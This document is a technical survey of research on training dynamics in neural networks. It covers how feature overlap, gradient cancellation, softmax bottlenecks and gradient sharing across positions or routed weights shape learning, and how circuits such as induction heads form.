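The gain in the exponent depends on the data, because the exponent without overlap can itself be high.

| a | b | Exponent without overlap | Exponent with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.09 | about 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 | about 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | about 1 |
| any value above 1 | 0.5 | 1 | about 1 |

At b = 0.5, the two exponents are the same. For frequencies that fall linearly to zero, Chen and colleagues derive an exponent of 2 without overlap. If overlap still gave an exponent near 1 for such data, it would slow learning.

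The tenfold rise in the exponent overstates how much overlap speeds up training. The value of 0.09 applies only with infinitely many, increasingly rare features, but the experiment has 1,024. For that number, Chen and colleagues' formula for the loss without overlap gives a fall of about half between t = 10 and t = 100, and of almost three quarters between t = 100 and t = 1,000. With an exponent of 1, the loss would fall by 90% over each interval.

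The advantage is also temporary. The student with overlap has too few dimensions to reproduce every feature exactly, so its loss levels off above zero, while the full-width student's loss keeps falling toward zero. In the experiments, the final loss minus a fitted constant fell as about 1/K^1.3, where K is the student's width. A wider student therefore ends up better but takes more computation per step. With every tenfold increase in total computation, the width that gave the lowest loss a little less than doubled.

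Chen and colleagues do not know why the exponent is close to 1. Their calculation for the linear model explains why features learn at similar rates, but a single rate would make the loss approach its floor exponentially instead of as 1/t. They report that the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and the bias.

Only the student with overlap had these two parts, so the students differ in their output as well as in overlap. The two parts would probably do little for the full-width student, which has no interference to remove and never needs a negative output. Giving both students the same output would still be better.

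The choice of optimizer could matter more. The experiments used plain gradient descent, while language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam rescales the gradients, which may bring the learning speeds of common and rare features closer together even without overlap.

The random directions seem to matter little. When Chen and colleagues trained the directions too, the exponents were between 0.99 and 1.08, and the loss was only slightly lower.

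### A sudden slowdown in language models

Mircea and colleagues trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps each. On a plot with logarithmic axes, each model's loss fell along a fairly straight line for about 5,000 steps, then along a much flatter one. They call this slowdown loss deceleration. They also found it in two larger models from the open OLMo project, including one with 7 billion parameters.

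| Model | Step of the slowdown | Loss at that step | Exponent before | Exponent after | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

For the model with 144 million parameters, doubling the training time lowered the loss by 14% before the slowdown and by 1.6% after it. Larger models slowed down at a lower loss and improved faster afterward.

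These exponents are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who subtracted a constant from the loss before fitting. Mircea and colleagues set that constant to zero, although the loss can't reach zero because no model can predict text perfectly. A loss that approaches a positive constant flattens out on logarithmic axes, so their fits make late progress look slower than it would with the constant removed. This could explain part of the flattening, but it doesn't easily explain a sharp bend so early in training.

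### Measuring cancellation

There are two ways for the average loss to stop improving. The losses on individual tokens may hardly change, or they may change a good deal in both directions and cancel. To separate the two, Mircea and colleagues define destructive interference as

D = 1 − |sum of the values| / (sum of their absolute values)

D measures how much the gradients from different examples cancel at one weight. It is 0 if they all have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. "Interference" here means this cancellation between examples, not overlap between features. Suppose four examples have the gradients +4, +3, +2 and −1 for one weight. Their sum is 8 and their absolute values add up to 10, so D is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. If the gradients later change to +4, +2, −1 and −3, the sum falls to 2 while the absolute values still add up to 10, so D rises to 0.8. The average gradient has fallen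 from 2 to 0.5, although the average absolute value is still 2.5.

The same formula works for changes in loss. If M is the average size of the change per token, the overall change is

|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

Mircea and colleagues compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. During the slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, which cut progress tenfold. M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which cut progress by a further factor of only 1.5. The researchers call this state zero-sum learning, because lowering the loss on some tokens raises it on others.

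D depends on the length of the interval, since comparisons over more steps show less cancellation. The interval from t to 2t grows during training, so this effect should have lowered D over time, which makes the observed rise more convincing.

The gradients changed in a similar way. Cancellation between them was already high at the start of training and peaked at about the time of the slowdown. Calculating a separate gradient for every token usually took too much compute, so Mircea and colleagues approximated this by splitting the gradient by position in the text. They could calculate the exact gradients in models of up to 144 million parameters, and these followed the same pattern and canceled even more.

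They also tested whether the gradients could explain the changes in loss. After the slowdown, the change in a token's loss along an update closely matched the change predicted from its gradient. Steps that overshoot the best weights for some examples could also produce opposing changes in loss, but this would be more likely if the loss curved more sharply along the updates, and the curvature began to fall before the slowdown.

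*Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* (Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, described a different kind of opposition. It is between two parts of the gradient for the same token, whereas zero-sum learning involves gradients for different tokens. One part raises the score of the correct token, and the other lowers the scores of the other tokens. The two parts became completely opposed when small language models stopped improving.

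Mircea and colleagues (2025) attribute the slowdown to cancellation but do not identify its cause. They did not measure features or the overlap between them, so their result is not evidence that superposition slows learning. Gradients can cancel completely in a network without any superposition. Suppose the same words are followed by "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient for the score of "cat" is −0.5 when "cat" comes next and +0.5 when "dog" does, so D is 1. The model cannot predict the next word any better, even with more dimensions.

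### Why larger models slow down less

Larger models already have a lower loss when the slowdown begins. After 32 steps, the loss of the 37-million-parameter model was 0.76 lower than that of the 14-million-parameter model. By step 8,192, the gap had narrowed to 0.45. Mircea and colleagues attribute this early lead mainly to larger gradients in the first few steps, which seems to have little to do with cancellation.

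Larger models improve faster after the slowdown, possibly because their changes in loss cancel less. Their gradients, however, cancel more when averaged over all the weights. To explain this, Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more room for shared gradient directions, along which the loss on many tokens falls together.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (5, 1) for one example and (−5, 1) for another. The gradients cancel for the first weight but have the same sign for the second, so lowering the second weight slightly reduces the loss on both examples. Adding more weights whose gradients cancel would raise the average cancellation without preventing this step. Consistent with this, the larger models had more weights with relatively little cancellation, especially after the slowdown.

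This explanation fits the measurements, but so does a simpler one. A small model may be closer to the lowest loss it can reach, where the gradients of individual examples are not zero but average to zero. The additional shared directions could mean that a larger model still has something to learn.

Measurements of single steps complicate the explanation further. After the slowdown, larger models showed less cancellation on the batch used for the step. On held-out text, however, cancellation had neared its maximum well before the slowdown. A single step in a larger model therefore seems to suit its own batch, but not necessarily other text. Yet larger models improve more on other text over many steps, and Mircea and colleagues leave open how the two findings fit together.

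The choice of optimizer can also affect cancellation, even when model size stays the same. In a separate comparison of models with 144 million parameters, the optimizer AdEMAMix usually produced less cancellation after the slowdown than AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. The loss also fell faster with AdEMAMix, with an exponent of 0.050 compared with 0.043. With another optimizer, Muon, cancellation rose sooner and the slowdown came at about step 1,600 instead of 5,700, though the run later became unstable. Batch size made no visible difference to cancellation.

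### Gradients that agree from the first step

Whether gradients agree depends on what a network has already learned. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements such as temperatures or sales. They compared it with a model of the same architecture that started from random weights. At various points in training, they computed the gradient for each of 32 held-out series and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients.

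In the pretrained model, the gradients were very similar from the first step, and the loss began to fall at once. In the random copy, their similarity stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the loss started to fall at about the same time. When the researchers trained all the weights, the random copy took about 6.8 times as many steps as the pretrained model to reach the same forecasting error.

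Roger and colleagues conclude that pretraining lets the model avoid the gradient conflict that Mircea and colleagues describe. But the random copy's gradients were initially close to perpendicular on average, rather than opposed. Some of the agreement between the pretrained model's gradients could also come from a correction that every series needs, such as a general shift away from the predictions the model learned from text.

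Their measurements of the hidden activations suggest another possible reason. On time series, the pretrained model's activations varied along about 50 effective dimensions on average, compared with about 440 in the random copy. During the first 500 steps, the copy's figure fell to about 10 and its gradients began to agree. Activations confined to fewer dimensions tend to overlap more, which allows larger gradient dot products if the error signals also agree. The researchers did not count how many features share those dimensions, so this isn't evidence of superposition. They used only one language model, and they note that the agreement might come from a statistical property of the pretrained weights rather than from the model's representations.

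### A slowdown without overlap or cancellation

The loss of language models falls more slowly than the 1/t law of the toy model. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted the losses of Pythia models during training with a power law plus a constant for the loss that training cannot remove. The exponents were close to ⅓, and OLMo models gave similar results. With an exponent of ⅓, halving the removable loss takes eight times as much training, compared with twice as much under the 1/t law.

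Their explanation is based on the softmax function, not on overlapping features or canceling gradients. A language model uses softmax to convert its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model has to make that token's score much larger than the others.

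Let β be the typical size of the scores, and suppose the correct probabilities are sharply peaked. Once β is large, the model has a noticeable loss only on inputs where the two highest scores are nearly tied. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to this slope, so β grows with training time t as t^⅓ and the loss falls as 1/t^⅓.

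A later paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), places the likely bottleneck in attention rather than at the output. Attention heads also use a softmax, which sets how much information they take from each earlier token. Liu et al. found that the scores in some attention heads of Pythia-12B grew roughly as t^⅓ late in training, while those at the output did not. They then trained a smaller Pythia model to match another model's raw output scores, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The output scores soon stopped growing, but the removable loss still fell with an exponent near ⅓.

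This account is compatible with cancellation, because the average gradient can be small while individual examples have large, opposing gradients. But it removes one reason to blame overlap for slow training, since a network can follow the same law without overlap. It also makes applying the toy model's exponent of 1 to language models risky, because Chen and colleagues used squared error and no softmax, which leaves out the bottleneck that Liu and colleagues describe. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the results on training time and on model width each depend on their own assumptions.

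### How both results could be true

Overlap can speed up learning at first and hinder it later. Suppose two features share one weight w, whose correct value is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients for the two features are w − 1 and w − 0.5.

| Weight w | Gradient for feature 1 | Gradient for feature 2 | D | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
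| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.085 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 1 | 0.0625 |

At first, every training step reduces the error for both features. Once the shared weight w passes 0.5, their gradients point in opposite directions, and at 0.75 they cancel, so learning stops with some error remaining. If each feature had its own weight, both gradients and the loss would fall to zero.

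The students with overlap in Chen and colleagues' model should go through something similar. When their loss levels off, their gradients must average to nearly zero even though errors remain, so the gradients should cancel almost completely. But the language models in Mircea and colleagues' experiments slow down after only about 2% of training, and nobody has shown that they have run out of room for features by then.

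An experiment could connect the two results by measuring D in a toy model while varying the overlap. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) studies forgetting in a similar way. It fixes the features in advance, so it can track how strongly the network represents each feature and how much that feature overlaps with the others. The teacher-student model also has known features, and its correct outputs contain no randomness, which rules out the kind of cancellation seen with "cat" and "dog".

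All the students in such an experiment should have the same optimizer, ReLU and bias. If overlap causes the slowdown, students with less overlap should show less cancellation, and the bend in their loss should come later or disappear. Adding dimensions would reduce the overlap but also add weights, which might create shared gradient directions for other reasons. A better experiment would keep the width fixed and either vary the number of features or compare random directions with directions chosen to overlap as little as possible.

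One could also split the gradient dot products into contributions from pairs of features, to see whether gradients oppose each other because different features overlap or because the correct output for a single feature differs between examples. In a language model, this would require a dictionary of features, and it is uncertain whether the dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses.

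## What happens when gradient sharing is measured or blocked?

Transformers trained only to predict the next token also learn features that don't help predict it. For example, a model trained on board game moves represents parts of the board that have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues asked where the training signal for these features comes from. One possible source is other positions in the same sequence, which use the same weights.

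### Splitting the gradient

Take the activations of one layer at one position *i*. Rofin and colleagues split the gradient of the total loss into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the prediction at position *i* and passes through these activations.
- The pre-cached part also passes through them, but comes from predictions at later positions, whose attention heads read from position *i*.
- The shared part comes from every path that avoids these activations. It can still change them, because the weights that compute them also operate at other positions.

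They calculate the parts by computing the gradient twice, once normally and once treating the chosen activations as constants. The second calculation cuts every path through the activations, so it gives the shared part. Subtracting it from the normal gradient leaves the direct part for the loss at position *i* and the pre-cached part for the other losses. The three parts therefore always add up to the full gradient.

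A network with one weight, w, and two positions shows how this works. The inputs are 1 and 2, so the activations are w and 2w. The first output is w, and the second is the sum of both activations, 3w. The correct outputs are 0 and 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the activation at the first position splits as follows.

| Weight w | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared | Total |
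|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first output would be correct if w stayed at 0, but training raises w to 0.9 because the second position requires a large weight. Two thirds of that increase comes from the shared part.

### From gradients to features

A gradient covers all the weights, so its size says little about any one feature. To connect the two, Rofin and colleagues train a model and fit a linear probe for the feature, which gives a direction d. They then measure how far the feature's readout at an earlier point in training is from its final value:

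R = ½ (d · h_now − d · h_final)²

h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and position. The influence of a gradient part G is the dot product of G and the gradient of R. A small training step against G changes R by about −η times this influence, just as a step on one example changes the loss on another. A positive influence means the step brings the feature closer to its final form. If the training steps are small, η times the sum of all three parts' influences over the run roughly equals the mismatch at the start.

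The probe's direction is unknown until training ends, so the researchers train every model twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. They also adapt the method to Adam by keeping a separate running average for each of the gradient's three parts and rescaling them all in the same way.

### Blocking the gradients

Researchers can also block part of the gradient and see which features fail to form. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, which blocks the pre-cached part, the gradient that flows from the loss at one position to the model's computation at earlier positions. The model can still read information from those earlier positions.

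Rofin and colleagues block sharing by using one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it, which they call untied training. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, so pre-caching remains possible unless the training is also myopic.

They tested both on small transformers, using sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten predictable ones. In the Majority task described earlier, the second half repeats the most frequent tokens of the first. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the tokens that most often came right after the token "A". A model can solve this with two attention layers, where the first marks each token that follows an "A". The table gives the accuracy on the first predictable token.

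| Task | Normal training | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In both tasks, the relevant feature is useless in the random half. Probes found it least reliably there when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and sharing, and more reliably when they allowed either. For Majority, most of the influence in the random half came from the shared part until the tenth token, where the feature first helps to predict the next token.

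In Conditioned Majority, gradient sharing cannot teach a myopically trained model to represent whether the previous token was "A". That information doesn't help with the immediate prediction at any position, so no position produces a gradient for learning it that could affect the others through the shared weights.

Gradient sharing can also hurt how well a model learns a feature. On Conditioned Majority, the feature was easier to read from the untied model than from the normal one. Pre-caching clearly drove the learning of the feature in the untied model, while the normal model showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the second half led the normal model to learn a less robust shortcut.

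### OthelloGPT

Othello is a board game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and capture opposing discs trapped between their own. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves from only the list of earlier moves. The board is never part of its input, but researchers can read the state of the board from its activations. Later studies found this representation fragile, especially for boards that share the same legal moves.

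Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on about 5 million random games. They counted an occupied square as relevant if changing the owner of its disc would change the set of legal next moves, so a square's relevance can vary from board to board. Probes were more accurate on relevant squares than on irrelevant ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient.

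| Part of the gradient | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the shared influence is clearly positive. Based on the midpoints of the intervals, shared influence accounts for about 6.4 of the total of 7.2. This explains why the model represents these squares at all, and the lack of detectable direct influence explains why it represents them less well than relevant squares. Even for relevant squares, shared influence matters about as much as direct influence.

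These figures come from one training run, so the intervals don't account for differences between runs. The measurements cover only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move, and the results for individual squares were noisy.

Pre-caching matters a great deal to OthelloGPT, even though its measured influence is small. When Rofin and colleagues trained the model myopically, training became unstable, the model never reached normal performance, and probes decoded the board much less accurately. The measured influence is small because it includes only pre-caching at the chosen position. If a later prediction improves a feature at move 20, and the same weights compute that feature at move 12, the improvement counts as shared influence for move 12.

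### Language models

Most results for language models concern pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and found a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Most of what GPT-2 passes to later positions therefore seems to be features that already help with the current prediction. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew.

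Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for normal training. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from where each blocks the gradient. An attention head computes a key for each token, which helps determine how much later positions attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Wu and colleagues let gradients from later predictions update the weights that compute keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the keys and values, which would prevent those updates. The models, data and length of training also differed.

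In the story models, grammatical features such as parts of speech were about as easy to read after myopic training as after normal training. Pre-caching had more influence than the direct part on only one feature, a token's position in the story, and only in the middle layers.

Rofin and colleagues could not retrain Gemma 2, so they removed one dictionary feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features with extreme ratios between these effects, in either direction, were often related to code or text structure. Neither this comparison nor their influence measurements for the story models include the shared part, so they don't show how much language models rely on sharing across positions.

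The direct and pre-cached parts can compete, because both shape the same activations. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave the two parts largely separate activations by inserting an extra token after each original one and having the model make its prediction there. Nearby later positions can still read from the extra token, but positions more than 64 tokens later can read only from the original. In models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068.

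The extra token also gives the model more computation. A control with the same computation but no separation was about 0.02 worse than the separated model, so separation accounts for a third to a half of the gain. The two kinds of token still use the same weights, so the experiment reduces competition for activations but leaves gradient sharing in place.

### Gradient routing

Untied training divides the weights by position. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, divide them by content, so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. If a layer has the activations a, they pass on

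m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The mask m depends on the example. Whatever the mask, the next layer receives exactly a, so the network's output doesn't change. During training, the gradient passes back only where m is 1. Masks between 0 and 1 weaken the gradient instead of blocking it.

Their simplest experiment used an autoencoder that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. Gradients from the digits 0 to 4 could reach the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. Penalties on the size of the 32 numbers and on correlations between the two halves encouraged the halves to specialize.

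To find out what the bottom half contained, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from that half alone. This decoder could not change the encoding. The table gives its average error per pixel and the results of several variants.

| How the encoding was trained | Error on 0 to 4 | Error on 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
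| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties, trained only on 5 to 9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, size penalty, trained only on 5 to 9 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the decoder reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. The network had stored most of the information about the two groups of digits in different places, as intended.

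But routing alone did not achieve this. An encoding trained only on 5 to 9, without penalties, represented 0 to 4 just as well, although it had received no gradient from those digits. Blocking gradients controls which examples change the weights, but it can't prevent features learned from some digits from describing others. Presumably all digits consist of similar strokes and curves, so a feature for a curve in an 8 can also describe a 3. The size penalty penalizes keeping information that 5 to 9 don't need, and with it, training on 5 to 9 alone came close to the result of routing.

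Features can be easier to separate in other tasks. Cloud and colleagues also routed gradients in an image classifier with 100 classes, assigning 50 classes to each half of its channels. Brief tests suggested that routing caused most of the separation and that the penalty only strengthened it. Routing also made the classifier noticeably less accurate.

### When routed features attract others

Routing the gradients for a small part of the data can also affect where a network learns related features. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one dimension of its activations in 13 of its layers. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "California" as well as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients the researchers had not routed.

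They call this absorption and propose that routing first creates a useful feature in the chosen place, which then also improves predictions on related examples that the researchers didn't route. The smaller errors on those examples would leave less gradient to build the same feature elsewhere. Consistent with this, they found no absorption when labeled and unlabeled data had separate blocks of neurons and only one block was active at a time, so that a feature in the inactive block couldn't reduce errors.

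In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved a small set of neurons and one attention head in each block for Spanish. Text labeled as Spanish updated only this reserved part and the token embeddings, which both languages shared. Text labeled as English trained the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off. Unlabeled text updated everything. Deleting the reserved part after training should remove the model's Spanish.

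In one run, the unlabeled text contained 144 million Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training text contained only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. In models with 64 million parameters, this percentage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. The percentage was higher in smaller models.

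Shilov and colleagues also compared the sizes of the gradients in a trained model without any masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved part than English did, as absorption predicts. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the rest of the network. If the rest of the network learns little Spanish, gradient size alone can't explain why. The researchers suggest that the directions of the gradients matter, but they did not measure them.

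In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using the method to isolate biology raised the loss on other subjects by as much as cutting training computation by about 5% would have. The method also switches off the reserved part on some of the data, so this increase is not a clean estimate of how much gradient sharing normally helps.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to different kinds of data. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyzes a two-layer network in which one frequently repeated example updates its own set of weights and all other examples update the rest. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) routes hazardous text to removable experts, which are blocks of neurons that the model activates only for some tokens. The parts of the model that process every token stay frozen while the experts are learning.

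### Shared gradients without a shortage of dimensions

The gradient sharing in all of these experiments can be explained without superposition. The OthelloGPT model had 256 dimensions for the 64 squares of the board, enough to give every square a direction at right angles to the others. The models for the majority tasks had 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens. Positions share gradients in these models because the designers tied the weights, and they would still share gradients if the models were wider.

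The results don't rule out a contribution from superposition either. The shared part is whatever remains after subtracting the other two, so it mixes different effects. Some of it comes from training the same feature at other positions, such as the same square of the board at a later move. Some may come from training a different feature whose direction overlaps with the first. Even a model with enough dimensions for every square might not keep the squares' directions at right angles, since it also represents other things. Rofin and colleagues did not measure the overlaps or split the shared part by feature, so the positive influence on irrelevant squares is evidence for gradient sharing but not for superposition.

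Absorption is similarly ambiguous. "California" and "Oregon" are related, so a feature learned for one is useful for the other, and the two might share a direction in a network of any width. The evidence for a lack of room would be stronger if routing one feature to certain weights also caused unrelated features to be learned there, and if this happened to fewer unrelated features in a wider model.

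## Do shared gradients and superposition together explain how circuits form?

Gradient routing can determine where a network learns a feature, but it doesn't explain how a circuit with several parts starts to form. Gradient descent strengthens a part only if a slightly stronger version would lower the loss. In some circuits, no part lowers the loss until the others exist, so it is unclear what gradient would build the first one.

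### The induction head

Induction heads are the standard example. They help a transformer continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Maria Keller" and later "Maria" again. Two attention heads in different layers then work together to predict "Keller":

- A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The activations at "Keller" therefore record that "Maria" came just before.
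- At the second "Maria", the induction head attends to positions where the preceding token was also "Maria". This leads it to "Keller", which it copies to the output.

Without the previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match. Without the induction head, the circuit makes no use of the copied information.

The parts of a circuit could form one at a time if each were useful on its own. In ordinary text, a previous-token head might be useful on its own because the last two tokens together often predict the next one better than the last token alone. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this can't be the whole explanation. They trained a small transformer on sequences of random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice. In such data, the previous token helps to predict the next one only through the complete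 circuit. The model still learned to continue the repeated stretch, and its loss dropped suddenly when it did.

### Weak versions of every part

A small calculation shows how training could get started. Let a be the strength of the previous-token head and b the strength of the induction head. The circuit's output is their product, ab, and the correct output is 1. If the loss is ½(1 − ab)², the gradients are

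for a: −b(1 − ab)

for b: −a(1 − ab)

If both strengths are exactly 0, both gradients are 0 and neither strength changes. But if the random starting weights give a = 0.02 and b = 0, the gradient for b is −0.02, so b begins to grow, and a grows too once b is above 0. Training can therefore build on a weak version of the first part that the random weights already contain.

To explain how circuits form, Nanda and colleagues conjecture that an untrained network contains weak fragments of a great many circuits. In their view, most of these fragments are useless, and the gradients for those average to zero over many examples. The gradients for a useful fragment are also very noisy, but they have a consistent part that accumulates. If the noise in each example is 100 times as large as the consistent part, the accumulated consistent part matches the accumulated noise after about 10,000 examples,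 because random noise grows only as the square root of the number of examples.

For the induction head, the fragment could be an untrained attention head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Its output includes a little information about the previous token, which may be enough to make a weak induction head slightly useful. The conjecture is partly based on the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains smaller networks that happen to start with suitable weights.

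Nanda and colleagues also consider a random walk, in which the weights drift until they reach a half-formed circuit. They doubt that drift alone is enough, since an induction circuit occupies only a small region of the space of possible weights. They suspect that random drift, circuit parts that are useful on their own, and lucky starting weights all contribute.

They describe an untrained layer as a "superposition" of partial circuits, meaning a sum of them. Such a sum doesn't require more features than dimensions. If two layers have 1,000 neurons each and the weights between them are random, with a typical size of 0.03, any feature in the first layer has a connection of about ±0.03 to any feature in the second, even if all the features within each layer are at right angles to each other. Overlapping features would increase the number of partial circuits, and trained networks can compress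 many circuits into the same weights, but the conjecture doesn't depend on either.

### Gradients that add up

A network could also lower its training loss by memorizing each example separately, so the explanation needs a reason why a circuit that serves many examples would grow faster. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, suggests that the reason is simply addition. Suppose the gradients of two examples each consist of a common part c and a private part, p₁ or p₂. Their sum is

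p₁ + p₂ + 2c

The common parts of the examples' gradients add up, and each example benefits from the whole sum, so the common part's advantage grows with the number of examples. Suppose 100 examples each have a gradient with a common part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and the private parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part. The common parts add up to a length of 100, while the private parts combine to only 30. For any one example, the common part reduces the loss about 11 times as much as the private part does. With only five examples, the private part would reduce it more.

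Chatterjee also uses shared gradients to explain generalization. Removing one training example hardly changes a gradient direction that many other examples share, so what the network learns along that direction is more likely to work on new examples too.

To test the idea, Chatterjee trained networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits after shuffling the labels of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. Wrong labels should make the gradients of similar pictures less alike. Every network eventually fit all its training labels, but this took longer when more labels were wrong. The networks also learned the correctly labeled pictures faster than the mislabeled ones. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the correctly labeled pictures accounted for more of the fall in loss at first, and the mislabeled ones accounted for more after the network had learned the correctly labeled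 ones. This pattern was much less clear with three quarters shuffled.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures agreement between gradients as coherence, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. Coherence is 1 if all gradients are identical, 1/N for N perpendicular gradients of equal length, and 0 if they cancel. High coherence does not guarantee generalization. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) cites a more extensive analysis from 2020, which found further evidence that coherence and generalization are connected but called the connection "complicated". One complication is that a few difficult examples can dominate the gradient once the network has learned the ordinary ones.

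### When memorization comes first

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves on them abruptly. Shared gradients therefore don't always lead a network to learn the general solution before it memorizes examples.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. Its general circuit represents numbers as angles and adds them by combining rotations. They tracked the circuit's growth by removing either its contribution to the output or everything else.

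The network had memorized the training pairs by about step 1,400. From then until step 9,400, the general circuit gradually took over, although the loss on new pairs hardly moved. That loss fell sharply only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the general circuit. The abrupt improvement therefore came after most of the circuit had formed.

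The product ab suggests why a general circuit can form late even if its gradients agree on every example. The gradient for each part depends on how many examples the circuit helps and on how strong the other parts already are. While all the parts are weak, a simpler circuit that memorizes a single example can have a larger effect.

### Pope's hypothesis and Shah's objections

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposed that general circuits eventually replace memorizing ones because more examples reinforce them. "General" here means only that a circuit gives the right answer on more of the training data. Pope illustrates this with a network that memorizes two training examples. It could use two attention heads, one for each example, or a single head that recognizes either input and gives the matching answer. Both examples train the single head, but only one example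 trains each of the separate heads.

Pope's argument works in the following case. There are N training examples, and the output for example i is G + mᵢ, where G is the strength of a general circuit and mᵢ is the strength of a circuit that memorizes example i. The correct output is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. If all the strengths start at 0, G grows N times as fast as each mᵢ, because every example increases G but only example i increases mᵢ. Training ends with G = N/(N + 1), which is ⅔ for two examples and 0.99 for a hundred.

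It doesn't work if the network memorizes first. Then G is 0 and every mᵢ is 1, so all the errors are 0. The gradients are 0 as well, and G never grows, no matter how many examples it could help.

Pope answers that memorizing circuits don't stay intact, because training on other examples, random variation between steps and weight decay all damage them, and only one example ever repairs each circuit. A step on another example can damage a memorizing circuit only if the two share weights, so unrelated memories would have to interfere with each other, as overlapping keys do in knowledge editing. Pope doesn't measure this interference, and damage from other examples should become small once the training loss is near zero, because the steps are then small too.

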